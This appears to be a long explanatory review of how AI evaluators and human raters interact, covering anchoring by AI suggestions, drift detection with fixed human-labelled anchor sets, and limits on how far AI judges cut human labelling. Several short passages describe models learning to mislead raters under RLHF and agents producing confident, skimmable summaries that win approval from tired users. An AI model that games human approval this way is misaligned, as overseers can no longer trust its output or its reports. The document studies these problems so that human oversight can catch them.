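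The workers' majority labels matched 40% of GPT-4's tags when workers couldn't see the tags, and 81–87% when they could. Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference. The suggestions didn't save time, but workers who saw them felt more confident. All five workers agreed with only 8% of GPT-4's tags without help, compared with 38% when the page highlighted them. This agreement rose because everyone saw the same suggestions, although researchers often treat such agreement as a sign of reliable labels.

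Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a model applies every correct tag and no others, and falls towards 0 as it misses tags or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Its score on one theme, health education and support, rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

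We can't tell from this which labels were better. The unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, so 0.47 may understate GPT-4's ability, and the suggestions may have taught some workers how to apply the themes. But we can't use the assisted labels to decide, because they depend on the model they are meant to evaluate. Using them would also change what a health department learned from the conversations. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while workers with text suggestions found 19.

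The experiment used ordinary crowdworkers and a deliberately ambiguous task. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts or people who know the community might resist the suggestions more.

### Answering first

If a suggestion influences people because they see it before making up their minds, the obvious remedy is to have them answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the probability that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. An invented AI system gave an assessment that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

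In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, found a similar effect. When the statements suggested innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's assessment.

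But much of the benefit disappeared once people saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answer. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right about the third case, but only 32 were still right in their final verdict. Of the 42 whose final verdict was wrong, 10 gave the AI's answer and 32 chose "medium". The group's final accuracy of 43.2% was not clearly better than the 34.2% of the other group, who judged with the AI's assessment in front of them.

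People who judged first also did worse when the AI was right. In the first two cases, 35.1% of them got both right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the assessment first. A company can therefore train on the final label, which benefits from the AI's help, and check its evaluator against the first answer. To do both, its software must store the first answer instead of overwriting it.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a working version of this procedure. Annotators labeled what a piece of text revealed about its author and saw a language model's answer only after giving their own. The model caught some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the writer is vegetarian. An expert then reviewed a subset, focusing on disagreements.

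Reviewing only the items where the evaluator and the person disagree makes the evaluator look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example, the evaluator is wrong on 10% of items and the person on 20%, and they disagree on 26%. A perfect expert could correct all of those. On another 2%, both are wrong in the same way, so the expert never sees them, and the evaluator's error rate measured against the corrected labels is 8% instead of 10%. The gap is larger if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

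### Keeping some labels unassisted

A company can avoid most of these problems by having people label a random subset of items without help. It can then use the assisted labels for training and the unassisted ones for auditing. The unassisted labels will contain more errors, but the disagreement formula can allow for those errors if they are independent of the evaluator's.

The company also can't tell whether assistance makes raters copy the evaluator or makes them more accurate just by comparing how often assisted and unassisted raters contradict it. In the example above, unassisted raters contradict the evaluator on 26% of items. Suppose assisted raters contradict it on only 15.6%. They may be copying the evaluator's answer on 40% of items, which would ruin the labels for an audit. But the same figure would result if they copied nothing and the assistance cut their own error rate from 20%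 to 7%, which would improve the labels.

To tell these apart, the company could plant wrong verdicts on items whose correct answers it already knows and count how often raters reject them. If the planted errors are typical, raters who copy 40% of verdicts will reject about 48% of the wrong ones, and raters with a 7% error rate will reject about 93%. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the test could make raters look more careful than they are.

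Another possible remedy is to assist raters with a model from a different family, so that they don't see the evaluator's own mistakes, but this would help less than one might hope. In the tagging experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found that Meta's Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's tags but only 0.44 against the unassisted human labels. A rater who followed Llama's suggestions would therefore probably move closer to GPT-4 as well.

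A rough calculation shows how much a company might gain by using another company's model as the helper. Suppose a rater working alone contradicts 80% of the evaluator's mistakes, but follows a helper model on half of all items. If the helper is a copy of the evaluator, the rater contradicts only 40% of the mistakes. Suppose instead that the helper comes from another company and contradicts 40% of the evaluator's mistakes, which is roughly what Hossain and colleagues' figures imply for two frontier judges. The rater then contradicts 60%, so switching helpers recovers half of the 40 percentage points lost when the rater was given a copy of the evaluator.

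*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a method for extracting information from historical documents. The method treats agreement between two independent models as a sign of quality. When the models disagree, a person sees both outputs and has to choose between them rather than simply accept a single suggestion. But if both models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement, so presumably nobody checks the output.

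### People write the criteria and models do the matching

Unassisted labelling is hard work, and Dietz (June 2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it also produces poor references. Experts who have to give a long answer a single score get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. If they are asked to correct a model's verdict instead, they approve it without much thought. Dietz proposes that people should decide what a good answer contains, and that a model should only check whether an answer contains it.

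In one of her examples, an expert reads several anonymous systems' answers about the growing demand for avocados, in random order. The expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and adds a short note. A language model turns the passage and note into a question, such as how rising demand has contributed to crime there, and the expert can edit the wording. Each question is called a nugget, and the expert marks it as something an answer must have, should have or avoid. The model then grades how well each answer covers each nugget and quotes the passage it relied on. The expert can see these matches while editing a question, and rewrite it if it turns out to be too narrow or too broad.

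The model can't add a criterion of its own, and a person can trace a surprising score to a particular nugget and quotation. That makes mistakes easier to find than in a single overall score. But the model can distort the expert's note when rewriting it, or fail to recognise a nugget that an answer expresses in unusual words. And because experts take their ideas from the systems' answers, they may overlook a fact that every system left out.

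In the last step, the expert checks whether the final ranking of the systems matches their own impression, and can change the weights if it doesn't. This may expose a bad nugget, but an expert who keeps adjusting the weights until the ranking looks right is no longer testing the judge. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no user study, so we don't know whether experts using it produce better evaluations than experts who label alone.

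### When approvals become training data

Many people now judge AI output without thinking of themselves as raters. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as editing a company's code, often ask users for permission before acting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how these approvals could gradually lose their value.

A user who has to approve one request after another gets tired and stops reading them closely. The developer counts each approval as a success and uses it to train the next version of the agent. That version learns to write whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users then find it even harder to notice a problem, and their approvals carry still less information. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approvals that no longer mean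 someone has checked the work.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, and researchers have measured only parts of it. The experiments on fact-checking, tagging and criminal cases show that people accept wrong AI output more readily when they see the AI's answer before giving their own. They don't show that people get worse as they tire, a claim for which Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other kinds of automation and users' accounts of working with agents. The DeepMind raters improved with practice, but they were paid to judge sentences and weren't trying to finish another job at the same time.

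Older evidence shows what can happen when models are trained on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training small models on rewards that imitated human judgment made people approve their answers more often, including wrong ones, but made the answers hardly more correct. The study used a single round of training, and the rewards didn't come from tired users.

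Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop over several rounds. One way would be to extend the design of *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), which divided 21 students into three groups. One group labelled tweets without suggestions, another saw suggestions from a fixed model, and the third saw suggestions from a model that the researchers updated between rounds. Every round included 30 tweets that experts had already labelled. Comparing the last two groups over more rounds, with agents' requests in place of tweets, could show whether retraining makes people's judgments worse.

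Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent's user has to approve actions, often in the middle of a long plan that the user must keep in mind. The DeepMind results are a reason to doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since raters who saw the AI's reasoning together with its verdict were among those who relied on the AI too much.

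Their proposed remedies include having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, planting known errors, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They acknowledge that tracking how fast and how often people approve is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

A developer can't tell from a rising approval rate whether the agent has improved or its users have stopped reading. To find out, the developer could have someone else judge a random sample of approved actions using the raw record of what the agent did, without seeing the agent's summary or the user's decision.

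## Detecting a change in an AI evaluator with fixed human labels

A drop in an AI evaluator's average score can mean either a worse product or a stricter evaluator. A company could try to rule out the second explanation by using fixed instructions and a dated version of the model, but the model may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. An effect appeared in every May run and in no June run, and the paper infers that OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it. This is one case and the inference is indirect, but customers can't inspect a model that runs on someone else's servers.

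Companies also change their evaluators on purpose, and changing the wording of an evaluator's instructions can have a large effect. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model rate how toxic a chatbot's replies were. When they replaced a short rubric with the longer guideline that the human raters had used, the model's agreement with those raters rose from −0.40 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A company also can't assume that a newer model will score more accurately. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax models as judges and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy in any of its nine comparisons.

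### Scoring the same replies again

Li proposes to separate the two explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the evaluator re-scores at intervals. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside perhaps 200 replies that people have already scored. Then, after every fifth new reply, the evaluator also scores one of the 200, picked at random. An update to the product can't affect these old replies, so if their scores shift, the evaluator must have changed.

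For each anchor, Li calculates

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

where y is the evaluator's current score and h is the stored human label, both between 0 and 1. Suppose people gave a reply 3 points out of 4, or 0.75. If the evaluator also gives it 0.75, g is 0.5. If it gives one point less, g is 0.375, and if it gives one point more, g is 0.625. The method compares these values with q, the average of g when the original evaluator scored the whole anchor set. The evaluator doesn't have to agree with people to pass, as long as its average distance from them stays the same.

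The human labels cancel out of this comparison. If the evaluator used to score anchors 0.05 above the human labels on average and now scores them 0.02 below, its scores have dropped by 0.07. The company would get the same figure by comparing the new scores with the evaluator's old ones, so it could detect the change without human labels. It needs the labels to see whether the new scores are closer to people's judgments than the old ones were, and therefore whether to keep the new version.

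### Evidence that multiplies

One low score proves little, so the method has to accumulate evidence over many anchors. We can think of the evidence as the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar. Before each anchor, the gambler bets that the evaluator has become stricter. The result multiplies the gambler's money by

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet. It can depend on the anchors scored so far but not on the one about to be scored.

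Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is 1.6. An anchor that scores one point below its label multiplies the money by 1.2, one that matches its label leaves it unchanged, and one that scores a point above multiplies it by 0.8. After two low scores, a match and a high score, the gambler has 1.2 × 1.2 × 1 × 0.8, or about $1.15. If every anchor scores a point low, the money passes $100 at the 26th anchor, which is 130 new replies after the change. If half the anchors score a point low and the rest match, it takes about twice as long. In Li's simulation of a drop of one point out of four, the median delay was 120 replies.

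If the evaluator hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the bets are fair and the gambler's expected money stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%. If it were 2%, a gambler who stopped on reaching $100 would expect to finish with at least $2, which is impossible when the bets are fair and the gambler starts with $1. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. Because the 1% limit covers the whole future, the company can check the total after every anchor without increasing its risk of a false alarm.

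Li's main dataset has five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness. For each one, the method runs one gambler who bets on stricter scores and another who bets on more lenient ones. Each of the ten gamblers is limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%.

An ordinary significance test offers no such protection when someone keeps repeating it. In what Li describes as the usual industry practice, a company compares its most recent anchor scores with the baseline and repeats the test, at the 5% level, each time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Each test has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, but one stream contained about 240 anchor scores, and 27 independent tests would already have a 75% chance of producing at least one. (These tests overlap, so it takes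 more of them.)

### Blaming the product or the evaluator

The company also needs an alarm for the product itself. Li runs a similar set of bets on new replies, which pay off when quality scores fall. A rule then combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts:

- "None" if neither alarm goes off.
- "Judge" if the anchor alarm goes off alone, before the product alarm, or within a set number of replies after it.
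- "System" if the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that number of replies.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter evaluator also lowers the scores of new replies and can set off the product alarm first. Suppose the company waits for 300 replies after a product alarm, and that alarm goes off at reply 900. If the anchor alarm follows at reply 1,050, the verdict is "judge". If it comes at reply 1,250 or never, the verdict is "system", and the company investigates its product.

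When both alarms go off close together, the verdict is "judge" even if the product has also got worse. Li reasons that scores from a changed evaluator can't support a conclusion about the product. So a "judge" verdict doesn't mean the product is fine, and the company still has to check it some other way.

### The simulations

Li tested the method on two public collections of human ratings, HelpSteer2, which covers answers from AI assistants, and the ratings of Reddit summaries by Stiennon and colleagues' labelers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the evaluator. Each run had 1,200 items and 200 anchors, with one anchor scored after every fifth item. Any change in the evaluator started at item 300.

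Li imitated a silent version change by replacing the evaluator with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model that gave slightly higher scores (by at most 0.07 on average for any criterion). Li imitated a policy change by keeping the original model but telling it to be strict and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. The table shows how often the rule's verdict was correct with a waiting period of 300 items.

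| What changed | Right verdict | Assistant answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Product got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New evaluator version | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions and worse product | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The 60 out of 60 result for the version change slightly overstates how well the rule performed. Two of those alarms seem to have come before the change, since Li reports a detection rate of 97% in a comparison that apparently excludes early alarms. The rule never attributed the version change to the product, but it was very unlikely to, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new version raised them. Detection was also slow, with a median delay of about 500 items.

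Stricter instructions are a better test because they make a false product alarm more likely. On assistant answers, the rule correctly identified the evaluator as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly identified the product in the other 10. With a shorter waiting period of 50 items, the number of wrong results rose to 29. On summaries, the rule was right in all 120 runs, probably because the strict instructions lowered those scores more, which made the change easier to detect.

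A company can't save money by using only a few anchors. Li repeated the test with 50 anchors, one after every 20 items, a waiting period of 50 items and an artificial drop of 0.25 in the evaluator's scores. The rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. The evaluator had changed in every run, but the product alarm went off long before the anchors had provided enough evidence. A company that trusted those verdicts might be worse off than one with no anchors, which would at least know that it couldn't tell whether the product or the evaluator had changed.

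The paper is a single-author preprint. Li inserted sudden changes into streams of recorded scores, all from Gemini models, so we can't tell from the figures how well the method would work with gradual changes or evaluators from other companies. Whatever the exact figures, the method's main advantage is that people label the anchors once and the company can reuse those labels for as long as they remain valid.

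### Changes that an average hides

An evaluator's individual scores can change a lot while their average stays almost the same. When Li switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average correctness score for assistant answers moved by less than 0.01, but 30% of the individual scores changed. Li's test measures only the average gap, so it would not detect a change like this if it affected every criterion.

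Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what else can change. They had successive versions of three open-weight models score a fixed set of research proposals that human reviewers had already assessed. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which a company could largely correct by adjusting the average. (The correction wouldn't restore the old ranking of individual proposals.)

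Gemma 4 was harder to correct for. Compared with Gemma 3, it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that reviewers had rated weakest and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. These shifts mostly cancelled out, leaving an average change of 0.11 that could have been due to chance. Gemma 4 was much better than Gemma 3 at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, but a company that watched only the average would have concluded that little had changed. Zhang and Yang could detect the improvement only because people had already identified the flaws.

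Mistral Small had the opposite problem. Version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. Its average score had also changed, so an anchor alarm might well have gone off. But adjusting the average would not have helped, because the scores no longer distinguished good proposals from bad ones.

Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new version of the evaluator on a few dozen anchors, with about 200 calls, before using it. The company first looks for bunched scores, and if it finds them, it shouldn't use the new version. If the ranking of the anchors has changed by more than the usual noise, the company should rescore old material or stay with the old version. If only the average has moved, it can adjust for the shift.

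They tried this on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the new version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations but still separated good proposals from flawed ones. On the larger set of proposals, it was stricter by 0.73. For Gemma, the anchors had overstated the average shift (0.30 against 0.11). A small anchor set can therefore show what kind of change has happened but may not give a good estimate of its size.

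### Errors that the anchors miss

An error that the evaluator had from the start, such as a steady preference for long replies, won't set off the anchor alarm either, because the baseline includes it. The stored labels can reveal the error, but only if the company examines the original gap between the evaluator and the labels separately for long and short replies.

A change on one kind of material can be nearly as hard to detect. If a new version is 0.25 stricter on replies that contain code, and these make up a tenth of the anchors, the average moves by 0.025. That is about a third of the largest shift in Li's version change, which took about 500 items to detect. If none of the anchors contain code, the average doesn't move. Li pools all topics because splitting 200 anchors between them would leave too few for each, and acknowledges that pooling makes a change confined to one topic harder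 to detect.

The material that matters most is usually missing from the anchors, because the product hadn't produced it yet when people labelled them. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured the consequences for coding agents, AI systems that repair software. The study compared 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 software problems. Three AI judges, which stayed the same throughout, assessed the repairs, and the software's own tests served as the reference. (Such tests are sometimes wrong too.)

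In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge made detectably different errors on the two versions. In eight, its scores indicated that the new version was better, but the test results couldn't establish this. The judges also accepted failed repairs more often when the repairs came from more capable agents, perhaps because they looked more convincing. As with the frozen reward model in the summary experiments, re-scoring older outputs would have shown no change. Jiapeng Li writes that anchors "certify the stability of the judge, not its validity" on the outputs a company wants to compare.

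Old labels don't help much to correct such errors either. When the study used each judge's error rates on the old version to adjust that judge's scores for the new one, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

### Anchors in the training data

An evaluator might also have seen the anchors during training. If it learned their human labels, it could reproduce them without judging the items. It would then agree closely with people on the anchors, while its scores on new replies could be no better than before, or even worse.

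Public datasets are the most exposed to this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites repeated warnings that models can look more capable than they are when test items have leaked into their training data. Both of Li's collections have been public for years, so Gemini may have seen some of their items, although Li's paper doesn't test for this.

Zhang and Yang tested for familiarity by asking each model to identify the proposals and checking the titles it gave. Qwen 3.5 recognised 12% of them and Qwen 3.6 recognised 29%. The two versions' scores also differed more on the recognised proposals than on the others. Zhang and Yang call this their weakest finding, because the recognised proposals were older and had received higher ratings from reviewers, and recognising a proposal doesn't prove that it was in the training data. But the increase in recognition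 suggests that an unchanged anchor set can become less reliable with each new version of the evaluator.

A company can reduce the risk by using its own unpublished replies as anchors and keeping their labels private. If the evaluator runs on a provider's servers, the provider still receives the replies when the evaluator scores them, so the company should also check whether the contract lets the provider train on them.

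### When people change their minds

Fixed human labels are a useful check only while they still describe what people want. People's standards can shift even within one grading session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers set up automatic checks for a language model that picked out the names of well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. The developers graded some outputs as good or bad, and a tool searched for checks that matched their grades.

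Five of the nine developers changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add rules when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing rules. Two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," hadn't considered whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike" until both versions appeared in the outputs.

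Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It can make an anchor set inconsistent before monitoring starts, since the first labels may follow a different standard from the last. One developer twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Asking raters to review their early labels against their revised criteria would help.

The study was small, and each developer had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. If that is right, new outputs can change what people want at any point, and this is likely to happen when the product is updated.

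The anchor test can't detect a shift in people's standards. If the evaluator and the stored labels stay the same, the gap between them doesn't change and the verdict is "none". The test can also make an evaluator look worse for following the new standards. Suppose Anthropic had stored its early crowdworkers' labels, which favoured evasive replies, as anchors and then updated its evaluator to match its later instructions. The alarm would have correctly indicated that the evaluator had changed, but the improvement would have looked like a mistake when compared with the stored labels.

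### Replacing old labels

Li recommends refreshing the anchors from time to time but leaves open how and when. A company would probably want to relabel some of its old anchors and add recent replies. Relabelling can show how far human standards have moved. If the same 100 replies averaged 0.70 two years ago and average 0.62 now, people have apparently become stricter. But the new raters may just be stricter than the original ones, so it helps if some of the original raters take part.

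The company also needs a new baseline for any recent replies it adds. If the provider has withdrawn the original version of the evaluator, the baseline has to come from the current version and will include any unnoticed change. An evaluator that became 0.03 more lenient before each refresh might never set off an alarm, yet after four refreshes it would be 0.12 more lenient than at the start. To guard against this, the company can keep scoring some of the old anchors and comparing the results with their original baseline.

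The new labels also have to come from people who don't rely on the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator scores replies with a confident tone 0.20 too high, and the new raters see its scores and accept them. The human labels then contain the same error. If the provider later releases a version that no longer overrates confident replies, its scores on those anchors will fall by 0.20. This improvement would look like a move away from human judgment, and the company might go back to the faulty version. Independent labels would let the company see that the new version had moved closer to human judgment.

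## How many human labels an audit still needs

An anchor set can show that an evaluator has changed, but not how good a company's product is today. To measure that, the company needs to know what share of current answers people would approve. It could have people label a few hundred answers and ignore the evaluator, or it could start from the evaluator's verdicts on all the answers and collect only enough human labels to correct them.

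### Correcting the evaluator's average

Suppose a company's AI evaluator approves 80% of 100,000 customer-service answers. The company picks 500 of the answers at random, and people label them without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The evaluator approves 81% of the 500, and people approve 74%. The evaluator's approval rate on the sample is 7 points too high, so the corrected figure for all the answers is 80 − 7, or 73%.

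This method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, apply it to AI evaluators. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the estimate is

estimate = average evaluator score on the large set + average of (human score − evaluator score) on the small set

The estimate is right on average whatever the evaluator's faults, because the small set measures their combined effect. The company doesn't need to know, for instance, that the evaluator scores long answers too highly. But the 500 answers must be a random sample of those the company wants to assess, so it can't reuse last year's labels or label only the answers that were hard for the evaluator to score.

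The precision depends on how much the evaluator and the people disagree. With N evaluator verdicts and n human labels,

variance = Var(evaluator) / N + Var(human − evaluator) / n

The first term is negligible when N is 100,000. If the evaluator and the people disagree on 15% of the 500 answers, the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.07², or about 0.145. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The human labels alone would give √(0.74 × 0.26 / 500), or 2.0 points. Without the evaluator, the company would need about 660 labels to reach 1.7 points, so using the evaluator reduces the number of labels needed by about a quarter.

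The company can do a little better by taking a weighted average of the corrected figure and the plain human figure of 74%. The best weight for the corrected figure is about 0.65 here, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points and makes the 500 labels as useful as 760. Using the corrected figure alone can be worse than ignoring the evaluator if it disagrees with people often enough, but using the average with the best weight never is.

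These calculations assume the human labels are correct. Suppose the raters copied the evaluator's verdict on 40% of the answers. The measured gap would shrink from 7 points to 4.2, and the corrected figure would rise to 75.8%. Disagreement would also fall from 15% to 9%, which would reduce the unweighted standard error to 1.3 points, so the company's estimate would look more precise even though it was less accurate.

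### Why the saving is limited

If the evaluator has scored a practically unlimited number of answers, the value of each human label is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.34, so each label is worth about 1.5 ordinary ones. More evaluator verdicts won't raise this limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no verdicts, no other correction that is right on average can do better with the same data.

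Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the evaluator is no more accurate than the model it grades. The evaluator can then save at most half of the human labels. "No more accurate" means that the share of answers on which the evaluator's verdicts match the human labels is no larger than the share the model gets right. The theorem also requires the verdicts to match the labels at least half the time. Because this condition compares judging answers with producing them, it describes a weaker evaluator only if the two tasks are about equally hard.

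The paper's proof uses calculus, but a shorter argument leads to the same limit. Suppose people would approve 90% of a model's answers, and someone has to guess their labels. Always guessing "approve" is wrong 10% of the time. If an evaluator matches people on at most 90% of answers, copying its verdicts is wrong at least 10% of the time. Doing the opposite or always guessing "reject" is no better, so even the best guess based on the evaluator's verdict is wrong on at least 10% of answers.

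The number of labels an audit needs depends on their variance, which for a yes/no label is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of approval. One of these two factors is the chance that the best guess is wrong, and the other is at least a half. If the best guess is still wrong 10% of the time once the evaluator's verdict is known, the remaining variance is on average at least half of that, or 0.05. Without the evaluator, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Each label used with the evaluator is therefore worth at most 0.09/0.05, or 1.8, labels used without it. For a model that people approve a share b of the time, the same steps give a limit of 2b, which never exceeds two.

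The table shows how many labels the company would need with each of four evaluators to get an estimate within 3 points at 95% confidence.

| People approve | What the evaluator does | Agreement with people | Human labels alone | Human labels with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Approves 95% at random | 90.5% | about 200 | about 200 |
| 90% | Rejects every bad answer and as many good ones | 90% | about 380 | about 210 |
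| 74% | The evaluator in the example above | 85% | about 820 | about 540 |
| 80% | Makes one mistake of each kind per 100 answers | 98% | about 680 | about 80 |

The evaluator in the top row approves the right share of answers and agrees with people 90.5% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because its verdicts contain no information about which answers are bad. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. A company that chooses an evaluator for its high agreement rate could therefore need as many human labels as before.

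The labels also have to be new for each version, because the evaluator's bias can differ between models. Comparing two versions takes far more labels. Suppose people approve about 74% of each version's answers, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. With separate samples, it would need about 7,500 human labels per version, or about 5,000 if it also used the evaluator from the example. Having people judge both versions' answers to the same requests would reduce these numbers, but measuring small differences between good models would still take many labels.

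### The limit in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much each label could be worth on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when a language model's answers replaced the answer key. The value stayed below two labels except when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two, and often far below, even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, GPT-4's verdicts made each expert label worth nearly two in some cases but never more than two.

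They also tried letting the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, express doubt by giving the probability it assigned to an answer instead of marking the answer right or wrong. This made every label more valuable, but the value stayed below two when Llama judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem has a version for scores like these.

The judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's evaluators. But the theorem still applies whenever a company releases a model that is better at its task than the available evaluators are at judging it. This is common for developers of the most capable models, whose evaluators are usually older models or copies of the new one.

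A weaker evaluator can be much less useful than the limit of two suggests if it makes all the mistakes the new model makes. On questions with two options, such an evaluator gives the same wrong answers as the model and so approves all of them. Dorner and colleagues show that each human label is then worth at most 1.125 labels.

The limit is higher when the evaluator is more accurate than the model. If the evaluator makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, each label is worth at most 2/ε. In the customer-service example, the evaluator is wrong on 15% of answers and the model on 26%, so the limit is about 3.5, but the actual value is only 1.5. In the bottom row of the table, the evaluator makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, so the limit is 20, and the actual value is about 8.

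Evaluators can be this good when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A model drafting a reply has to work out what the customer wants, while an evaluator may only have to check the reply's refund deadline against the company's policy. Dorner and colleagues also mention that evaluators can be this good on tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator.

But a very small sample is risky even with a very good evaluator. If the evaluator is wrong on 2% of answers, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of its mistakes. The company would then estimate the evaluator's bias as zero, with a misleadingly small margin of error. It can avoid this by choosing the sample size before it sees the labels, and by not treating a sample without disagreements as proof that there are none in the other answers.

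### Whether a model can replace a rater

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human raters altogether. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the remaining people.

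Suppose Ann and Ben approve a reply, Cara rejects it and the model approves it. With Cara left out, the model matches both of the others and Cara matches neither, so the model wins. With Ann left out, she and the model each match Ben but not Cara, which is a tie. Over all the items, the test calculates how often the model does at least as well as the person and how often the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if

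model's share > person's share − ε

by a statistically significant margin. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for making several comparisons.

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, a model can beat an expert who does better than it on 25% of items and worse on only 10%, provided there are enough items to establish this. A pass therefore means that the model's labels are good enough given what they save, not that the model labels as well as the expert.

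The choice of ε can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values with four models on ten datasets. Every model failed on all but one dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all of them passed when it was above 0.3. The full study used six models, and at the recommended values, at least one of them passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt.

A pass can also be weak evidence that a model judges well when most items have the same label. Experts who rated the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed on this criterion, apparently because it gave the top score about as often, while larger models did so only about 30% of the time. Such a model may agree well with human raters and still be poor at finding inconsistent summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight to correct for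 this.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, doesn't reward a model simply for choosing the most common label. It draws three human labels for each item and replaces one with the model's. It then compares agreement within the mixed groups with agreement within the human groups, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. By default, the model passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, agreement in the mixed groups has to be above 0.56.

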